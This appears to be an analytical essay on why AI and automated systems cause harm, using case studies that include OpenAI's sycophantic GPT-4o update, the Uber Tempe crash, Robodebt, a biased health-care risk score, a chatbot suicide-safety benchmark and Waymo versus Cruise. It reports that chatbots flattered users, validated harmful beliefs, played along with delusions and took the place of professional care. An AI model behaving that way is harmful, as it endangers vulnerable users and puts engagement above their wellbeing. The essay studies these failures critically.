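Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm, because each record counts once regardless of how much harm it covers. The Arkansas record covers thousands of people who lost care. Another covers scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a fake vet's fee.

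The incident totals also don't account for how much people use AI. Incidents rose by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025, but if use doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by about 22 percent. The OECD reports that incidents have declined as a share of all news about AI, but that share depends on what journalists choose to cover as well as on how safe the systems are.

Even an accurate rate of incidents per use would be weak evidence about their causes. The rate could fall because researchers found better safeguards or because lawsuits made companies use safeguards they already had. It could also rise without any company becoming more careless, for example if people began to trust the same chatbot with medical questions instead of recipes.

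## Did organizations know of the danger and of a remedy?

News reports seldom reveal what an organization knew before its system hurt someone. Four cases have much better records, thanks to official inquiries, insiders who talked to reporters, or researchers who checked a program's scores against patients' health. Those records make it possible to examine whether anyone knew of the danger and of a remedy, what the remedy would have cost, and who decided to go ahead without it.

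### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that determine which answers training rewards, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI later explained that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

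OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users complained right away, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

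OpenAI knew of the danger in general. Its published guidelines for the model already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The two accounts disagree about whether anyone recognized the problem in this version. OpenAI says its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users, and that, according to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

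Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But the newspaper's version makes it much harder to believe that the flattery came as a surprise. OpenAI published its account a week after the release, when it had an obvious interest in describing the problem as a blind spot. The reporters interviewed people months later, some of them anonymously, and those people may have remembered a vague worry as clearer than it was.

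The simplest remedy was to keep the old version for a few more weeks. A better one was to measure sycophancy before each release, which OpenAI did not do. Its ongoing research on related subjects had not become part of its release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so a company like OpenAI could have had one too. That doesn't show that Anthropic's test would have detected the problem in this version, or what score should have stopped the launch.

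Waiting would have made very little difference to users, who already had a working chatbot, but OpenAI would have lost some growth. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return daily.

OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable measurements, and that launching was "the wrong call." Neither account names who made the final decision, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. A rule letting the testers block a release would have been enough to change the outcome. OpenAI later promised something close to this, which required no new science.

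A good deal of evidence still supports the technical-knowledge explanation. Nobody at OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT more flattering. The engineers changed several things at once and could not predict how the changes would combine. The usual tests generally looked good, and a small group of users liked the model, but OpenAI's most vocal users then hated it. This is the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues described, and better research on testing would help close it.

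OpenAI's next step was in some ways more informative than the launch, because by then everyone knew about the problem. It restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been. OpenAI kept that version anyway because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It did not release a noticeably less validating default model until August.

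Each explanation fits part of this case. OpenAI apparently had no quick way to keep the improvements and remove the flattery, which is a gap in knowledge. It did have a safeguard, an older model, but judged that going back to it would sacrifice too much. It is difficult to say whether losing modest gains in coding and science for hundreds of millions of users would have outweighed the harm. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so most of these conversations probably involved other versions, and some of the people might have become ill without a chatbot.

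OpenAI had earlier warnings. In 2020, its language model powered Replika, a companion app that some emotionally vulnerable people came to depend on. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about companionship and manipulation in memos and on Slack, and OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

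Her remark is good evidence that people inside OpenAI understood the general danger five years before the update, but weaker evidence of what they knew in April 2025, since nobody in 2020 could have foreseen the effect of one new reward signal. In March 2025, however, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe, and Altman asked colleagues to look into them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, material exploiting children. They did not yet look for signs of psychological distress.

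### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

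The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers also had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software finally calculated that the car was about to hit her. It then delayed braking for one second. The engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They had also designed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. After the delay, it therefore only sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

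The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results somewhat overstate the system's performance. But a British test on a closed track also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

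Neither Uber nor anyone else knew how to build software that recognized pedestrians reliably enough to do without a human supervisor, so the safety of Uber's tests depended on the person behind the wheel. Uber knew about the software's limit. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

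That person was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber knew of remedies for this too, because it had used one of them. Until the fall of 2017, two employees rode in each car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional checks of video from inside the cars caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the Tempe operator's videos.

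The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed seven executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that some backup drivers lacked proper training or kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he proposed putting a co-driver back in every vehicle.

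Miller's email is unusually strong evidence because it describes both the danger and the remedy, but it has limits. The executives had less than a week to act on it. Also, the records that Uber gave the NTSB list only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. Either Miller was counting events that those records leave out, or he was exaggerating.

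Adding a second operator mainly meant paying another salary for each car, or running fewer cars for the same money. Reviewing the videos would have cost less. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had brought back the second person, installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds, and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. It had also moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should control the brakes, so Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. This last change required engineering, but it could evidently be done within nine months.

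Raji and Dobbe presented this crash as a failure of safety culture. The NTSB put it a little differently, naming the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listing Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. But the NTSB also explained that people get worse at monitoring automation as it fails less often. An organization that puts one person alone in a self-driving car that usually drives well should expect that person's attention to wander.

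It is harder to tell whether Uber had too little to gain from preventing the death. It had a lot to lose from a fatal crash. Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city for nine months and shut down its Tempe operation, and Arizona suspended its permission to test there. A company that had estimated these losses correctly would probably have paid for the second operator. Uber had no safety department at the time and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads, so it may never have made the estimate. The savings from removing an operator were immediate and easy to count. Weak incentives may explain why nobody measured the risk, but the decision to remove the operator looks more like Vaughan's account of NASA than a calculated trade of safety for money.

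### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated program known as Robodebt to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, pointed out that it was not technically an AI system. That makes it a useful example here, because its central calculation was simple enough for anyone to check.

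The program took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. If the average was higher than the recipient was allowed to earn on full benefits, and the recipient had not proved otherwise, the program treated part of the benefit as a debt. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. She could then receive a bill for benefits she had been entitled to.

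Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, before the program existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that there is no evidence this advice reached the program's designers at the Department of Human Services at the time.

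By February 2015, the designers knew of the legal problem. Their brief to ministers passed on the view that the program would need a change in the law, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The minister for social services agreed that the two departments should work on this. Less than two weeks later, a draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new law was necessary. It avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging, and Cabinet approved the program.

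The government also had a remedy, which it had been using for years. Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax and welfare records as a reason to look more closely. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment, and asked employers for details before claiming that anyone owed money. Robodebt was supposed to process 866,857 mismatches. Checking them all by hand would have been expensive, taking 43 years at the old pace, but the government could have continued to check only the most suspicious ones. The commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money people owed.

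Officials expected the program to save more than A$1 billion. A false debt looked the same in the accounts as a real one and counted toward the savings if the recipient paid it. The government therefore profited from the harm at first, instead of bearing a share of it. Staff also made mistakes harder to correct by deliberately leaving the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of recipients got in touch, which should have warned officials that the program would rely on averages for most people.

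Almost everyone involved in robodebt eventually lost, including the government. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the program unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) put the final cost to the government at about A$565 million. These losses were too far in the future to influence a budget in 2015.

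An independent legal opinion would have cost almost nothing by comparison. In January 2017, a lawyer at the Department of Human Services told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to consult the government's solicitor, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). The government did not ask its most senior legal adviser for a decisive opinion until 2019. He said that parts of the averaging process broke the law, and the program stopped shortly afterwards. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals go to Cabinet with legal advice on whether they need new legislation. If that rule had been in place in 2015, ministers would have seen the problem before they voted.

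Missing technical knowledge explains almost none of this. The software did have faults, such as counting some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names, but the averaging would have been unlawful even without them. The institutional explanation fits far better, although not every failure was about incentives. In a passage quoted in the Australian Government's response, Commissioner Catherine Holmes attributed the affair to "venality, incompetence and cowardice." *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an official who was uneasy about proposing the program without testing it on outsiders. A colleague agreed with her but felt there was no time. Nobody seems to have considered some of the legal questions, such as whether the government could add a 10 percent penalty to each debt.

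### A health-care program that predicted the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial programs to choose patients with complicated illnesses for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that gave each patient a risk score. Patients with high scores could get additional care. Among patients with the same score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

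The error arose because the developer had trained the program to predict how much a patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. They generally do, but black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients. The program therefore scored black patients as healthier than they were, and it could do so even while predicting costs accurately.

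Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the group that received extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5 percent. The calculation assumes that equally sick patients have an equal chance of selection. It shows how large the problem was, but a hospital that merely switched to a better program would not necessarily reach 46.5 percent.

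The obvious fix is to predict illness instead of cost. The researchers could see from patients' records that people with equal scores were not equally sick, so at least some of the necessary information was available. Retraining the program on that information would have been ordinary work for the developer, but medical records have a weakness similar to that of cost data. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have few diagnoses as well as low costs, so a carelessly chosen measure of illness could preserve part of the bias.

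There is some reason to think the developer chose cost out of ignorance. Every insurer already has cost data, and a program that predicts cost accurately will seem to be working. A summary of *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (2019) describes such measures as "convenient, seemingly effective proxies" and suggests that they can cause bias in many other settings. There is no evidence like Miller's email or the Australian lawyers' advice to show that anyone warned the developer beforehand.

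Yet the missing knowledge was not very advanced, and the problem seems better described as habit than ignorance. Researchers had long known that black Americans have less access to care, and the check that exposed the bias simply compares how sick patients with the same score are. A hospital could have asked for this check before buying the program. According to the study, the whole industry took the same approach, so a customer who compared several products would probably have found the same assumption in all of them.

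The incentives gave organizations no reason to change the habit. Insurers and hospitals that want to limit spending have a direct interest in predicting cost, and less interest in finding patients who are sick but cost little. The patients who missed out could not complain or sue, because they had no way of knowing that a program had scored them too low. In terms of the earlier model, the developer's share of the harm was probably close to zero until the researchers published their results.

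In both this case and the ChatGPT update, engineers needed a number to represent something difficult to measure, and they chose one that was easy to collect and commercially useful. Amodei and colleagues would recognize a badly specified objective in both. But cost data and thumbs-up ratings were convenient partly for business reasons, since hospitals record costs to get paid and OpenAI wanted users to like its product.

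### Hindsight and the investigator's job

Hindsight, which distorted people's judgments in the experiment about flood precautions, affects the four cases unequally.

Robodebt is the case least vulnerable to hindsight bias. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents, but the crucial warning was not hidden among them. Lawyers identified the exact flaw before the program began, and the brief that the responsible minister signed mentioned the need for new legislation. Someone who knew nothing about the later scandal could read that brief and see the problem.

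The evidence from Uber is mixed. In September 2018, Uber's engineers had new software that, in a simulation, detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the collision and braked in time. But they wrote it after studying her death, so it is weak evidence of what they could have done in March. The second operator and Volvo's brakes are better evidence that Uber had a remedy, since both were available before the crash and Uber had chosen to do without them.

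The case against OpenAI's launch decision suffers most from hindsight. OpenAI wrote that, "looking back," the testers had been hinting at something important, but warnings usually look that way to people who already know what followed. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Overruling the testers was a reasonable bet if they had felt uneasy about all five and the other four had turned out fine, but it was reckless if they had never objected before. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reported how often testers objected.

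For the health-care program, the record does not show that anyone before 2019 thought of comparing illness among patients with equal scores and decided against it. The check seems obvious now that Obermeyer and colleagues have done it, but at the time it was one of many comparisons a hospital might have made.

Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they are supposed to look for. The NTSB states that it does not assign blame, but its job is to recommend changes, and it can only recommend them to somebody who is able to make them. In the Tempe report, it identified two main safety issues, Uber's safety culture and the lack of government requirements for testing. It could not usefully have recommended that engineers discover how to recognize every pedestrian. This doesn't make its facts about the cameras or the second operator less reliable, but it helps explain why the conclusions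 put less emphasis on the software's failures.

The Robodebt inquiry also had a political origin. A newly elected government set it up to examine a program its opponents had run. Holmes wrote that at the outset she had expected to uncover how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, so she evidently had a low opinion of averaging before she heard the witnesses. But by then the previous government had already abandoned the practice and promised to repay the money.

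Holmes referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose later investigation provides a partial check on her conclusions. The commission examined documents and questioned more than 40 witnesses. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies and had concluded in 2017 that the program was operating lawfully. The commission cleared the remaining four of corruption, but it applied a narrower legal test than Holmes, so the two inquiries do not flatly contradict each other. Still, the facts about the program seem more certain than any judgment about what a particular official intended.

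The same bias can favor the technical explanation. OpenAI's engineers reviewed their own update and found badly weighted signals and missing tests, while newspaper reporters looked at the same release and found pressure to increase daily use. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm and traced the harm to the variable it predicted. Had they studied how hospitals buy software, they might have traced it to a contract that did not require evidence about patients' health.

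## Why do some developers' products cause more harm than others'?

The health-care programs all used cost to predict need, but chatbots differ widely. When a harm is common in one product and rare in a comparable one at the same time, a field-wide lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

### Eight chatbots and a user in crisis

Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, worked with the research group FAR.AI on MIRROR-Eval, a test that compares how chatbots treat people who are thinking about suicide. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers invented six users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, and wrote two versions of each, both thinking about suicide but only one with a plan. A language model played the user and talked to each product for 20 turns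 through its ordinary public interface.

The researchers tested four general-purpose chatbots, the companion app Replika and three characters on Character.AI, where users create and talk to fictional people. They ran ten conversations for each combination of product, user and version, for a total of 960. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as shaming the user, agreeing with a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care. One reply could get several marks.

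| Product | Harmful behaviors per conversation | Excess over the best product | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 3.2 | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 10.6 | 76.7% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 15.0 | 13.6 | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 15.9 | 14.5 | 85.0% |
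| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 17.4 | 16.0 | 86.7% |

The averages for Gemini, "Therapist" and "Best Friend" come from adding up the study's more detailed figures.

The differences are easy to see in the transcripts. When the simulated girl wrote that everyone would be better off without her, Claude and GPT-5.5 both asked in their first reply whether she was thinking of hurting herself. When the simulated widow said she was about to end her life, Replika answered as if she were going to bed. But nearly half of the conversations with Claude and GPT-5.5 contained at least one harmful behavior. The results are for products from mid-2026, and the makers of all four general-purpose chatbots have since released newer models.

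### Best practice and excess harm

Grok showed 12.0 harmful behaviors per conversation, 10.6 more than the 1.4 that Anthropic had already reached with Claude. Since 1.4 is the best that current practice achieves, missing technical knowledge across the whole field can explain at most about an eighth of Grok's total.

The 1.4 isn't necessarily due to missing technical knowledge, because even the best product may lack safeguards that somebody knows how to build. Liao and colleagues' breakdown by type of behavior gives some evidence of this. With users who had no plan, GPT-5.5's main fault was acting as a substitute for other people in the user's life, which Claude did much less. Claude sometimes played down a user's distress, which GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. Taking the lower of the two products' figures for each behavior, separately for users with and without a plan, gives a total of about 0.8.

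That figure is probably too optimistic, because correcting one fault can cause another, and choosing the lower of two noisy measurements makes the result look better than it is. The breakdown also adds up to about 1.7 for Claude, while the published average is 1.4, so the decimals aren't very reliable. Still, developers as a group may well have known how to do better than any of them did alone.

### Why 10.6 is only an upper bound

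Based on this comparison, weak incentives might explain at most 10.6 excess harmful behaviors by Grok, and the real number could be much lower.

One possible reason is that the know-how is private, so Grok's developer, xAI, may not have known how to match Claude at a similar cost. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Recognizing the danger sounds like the hardest part, and Grok did that in every conversation with a user who had no plan, yet it still averaged 8.9 harmful behaviors in those conversations. With users who had a plan, Grok's average rose to 15.1, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

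Private know-how explains even less about the companion apps. When the user had no plan, the apps gave a referral to crisis help in only 5.4 percent of conversations, compared with 82.9 percent for the general-purpose chatbots, even though crisis line numbers are public. Character.AI also had a content filter, which interrupted one conversation about a suicide plan at the eighteenth turn, but the conversation then resumed and the next reply was as harmful as the earlier ones. Liao and colleagues caution that their data can't show whether such failures come from training, the product's standing instructions or some other part of its design.

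Products also have different purposes. Someone who chooses a rude character may want rudeness, and a chatbot tells stories less well if it keeps stopping to recommend a counselor. However, the choice of character made surprisingly little difference on Character.AI, where "Best Friend" did slightly worse than "Bully Cheerleader" with users who had a plan. Different purposes also do little to explain Grok's results, since the researchers tested it as a general-purpose chatbot in its default mode. And if a company makes money by keeping people attached to a character, the product's purpose partly reflects that financial incentive.

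The judge, GPT-5.4, was a language model and could have been wrong. It might favor replies that resemble those of another OpenAI model, although it gave Anthropic's product the best score. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but the study reports no comparison between GPT-5.4's marks and clinicians' marks on the same conversations. The judge may also have reacted more strongly when users spoke explicitly about a plan. Such errors could easily change the order of two products with similar scores, but they would have to be very large to create a seven- or eightfold gap between Grok and Claude.

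A bigger problem is that the count gives all nine behaviors equal weight. Nearly two thirds of Grok's marks were for taking the place of professional care or of other people. In one conversation, it promised the widow to be there for her even at three in the morning. That may deepen her isolation, but it is much less dangerous than telling someone how to carry out a plan, which companion apps did more often than Grok. The conversations were also simulated, so nobody knows how many real injuries 10.6 extra marks represent.

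Other tests had similar results for the safest products. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score and that GPT-5.2 consistently avoided harmful replies. IBTimes UK describes another study, in which a simulated user had delusions. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were low-risk, while Grok tended to play along with the delusions.

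However, Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* reports that the newer Grok 4.7 was one of only two models with no critical failures in 50 replies. Rosebud, which makes a journaling app, gave many models five short scenarios that hinted at suicidal thoughts. It scored single replies, so its test could miss faults that emerge over 20 turns. But if Grok really did improve that much within a few versions, xAI was probably already close to being able to make it safer.

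### Do the differences follow incentives?

If weak incentives explain why some products cause more harm, products should be less safe where developers have less reason to prevent harm. This is only roughly true. The companion apps, whose business depends on users becoming attached, were mostly the least safe. But OpenAI also cared a great deal about how often people came back to ChatGPT, and GPT-5.5 was the second-safest product.

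Legal pressure doesn't match the ranking well either. Families have blamed products from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI for deaths, but OpenAI's products scored 2.1, Google's 4.6 and Character.AI's 15.0 or more. The companies may have had different amounts of time to respond, though.

xAI can train a leading general-purpose model, so it presumably has engineers who could train Grok to handle a crisis better. A lack of technical skill is therefore not an obvious explanation for Grok's poor results. Grok had also done badly on another kind of harm earlier in 2026, when its image generator caused a scandal. xAI's priorities are a plausible cause, but MIRROR-Eval contains no evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or decided.

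Companies' products change over time, which complicates the comparison. GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's flattering update, did badly with Lee, but the researchers found that GPT-5.2 had reversed GPT-4o's safety profile. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports the same trend from more than 50,000 conversations simulated by the nonprofit Transluce. The leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide, though most would still help write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. A developer with a bad product may therefore be a year behind the best one rather than permanently indifferent. The comparison cannot show whether it is behind because it started late, learned slowly or didn't care.

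### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless taxis allow a similar comparison using real crashes. In 2023, Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Cruise, 80 percent owned by General Motors, were both operating cars in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel, whereas the Uber car in Tempe had a person who could take over.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Federal rules at the time required companies to report even tiny scrapes by driverless cars, whereas people leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore used the companies' crash descriptions to select only those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers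 in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

Cruise's driverless cars had 38 such crashes in 2023 and Waymo's had 16, but Teoh and colleagues didn't calculate a rate for Cruise because it hadn't published the mileage they needed. In an article that Newsio (2023) republished, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that Cruise claimed more than 4 million driverless miles by September 2023. If Cruise had driven between 4 and 6 million miles by the time it stopped driverless operations that October, its 41 crashes in 2022 and 2023 amount to roughly 7 to 10 per million miles. In San Francisco in 2023, Waymo's rate was 2.44 per million miles and the rate for human drivers was 2.72.

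Cruise's excess over Waymo's crash rate corresponds to the 10.6 for Grok, and Waymo's remaining crashes correspond to the 1.4 because they happened despite the better company's practice. The excess is an upper bound here too. Cruise may have driven on harder streets or at worse times of day, and its engineers did not have access to Waymo's software, which Google's engineers had started developing in 2009. Other road users also caused most of both companies' crashes. The researchers thought Cruise's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 9 of its 41 crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo.

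Cruise's most serious crash happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, without detecting that she was underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, and she was seriously hurt. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) says a human driver would probably have stopped.

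The dragging was an engineering failure. Cruise's engineers had sensibly programmed the car to get out of traffic after a minor collision, but the car applied this rule to the wrong kind of collision. It's unclear whether a Waymo car would have done better, because none is known to have faced the same situation. The companies' crash rates are much stronger evidence of a difference between them than a single strange crash.

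Cruise's conduct after the accident is a separate matter. The next day, its staff met regulators and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but the internet connection kept failing. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) describes how Cruise's employees did not tell the regulators what the regulators probably could not see. Dan Luu, who summarized an outside law firm's report, notes that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that said their car had caused the accident. They told people about the other driver and left out the dragging.

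The law firm Cruise had hired concluded that nobody had meant to deceive regulators. It blamed failed leadership, poor internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). California's regulators took a harsher view and fined Cruise for being less than truthful.

Cruise's silence came after the woman's injuries, so it could only have caused later ones. Regulators can't order a company to fix a fault they don't know about, and Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road until later that month. A developer's conduct therefore matters most for whether a harm happens again.

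Cruise also seems to have had a lot to lose. California withdrew its permit, the company paid the woman roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. The possible state fine of $1.5 million (Fortune, 2024) was small by comparison. Cruise would probably have done better by being open with the regulators, so its silence looks more like bad judgment than a profitable choice.

### Waymo's trouble on freeways

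Waymo has since reported more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, warned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from earlier miles may be of little use for judging its current cars.

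That warning matters for freeways, which the insurance institute's study excluded because Waymo began carrying passengers on them only in November 2025. By June 2026, Waymo had reported more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

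Waymo paused freeway rides in May and began resuming them in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that earlier fixes had not stopped the "recurrent incursions." On November 11, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states and said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

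This looks more like missing knowledge than most of the Cruise affair does. Waymo knew about the fault, had lost its freeway service over it once and still hadn't fixed it six months later. But it also had a safeguard that worked, which was to stay off freeways or keep a trained person behind the wheel. Whether it was reasonable to drop that safeguard in July depends on what Waymo's tests had shown by then. Waymo's description of the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents" is hard to reconcile with its own recall report. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the freeway recall was the sixth for Waymo's driverless cars, after recalls for problems with flooded roads and stopped school buses, among others.

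Waymo and Cruise therefore probably differed in both engineering and conduct. Waymo's cars crashed less often on city streets, and Waymo described its freeway failures in a public report, while Cruise's staff let officials miss the most important seconds of a video. Waymo also voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies do not, so their crash rates per mile cannot be known. A company with a good record gains the most from publishing these figures, so the worst products may be the hardest to compare.

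## What happens when the pressure on developers changes?

Waymo and Cruise differed in their engineers, their software and their attitude to regulators, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of incentives. Studying one developer before and after its incentives change avoids some of these differences. If the institutional explanation is right, products should become less safe when competition intensifies, and safer soon after a scandal, a lawsuit or a new rule, even without new research.

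### Why a close race lowers safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. They were writing about a future system, but said the model also applies to other technological races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum of μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams. Losing is as good as winning when e = 0 and as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

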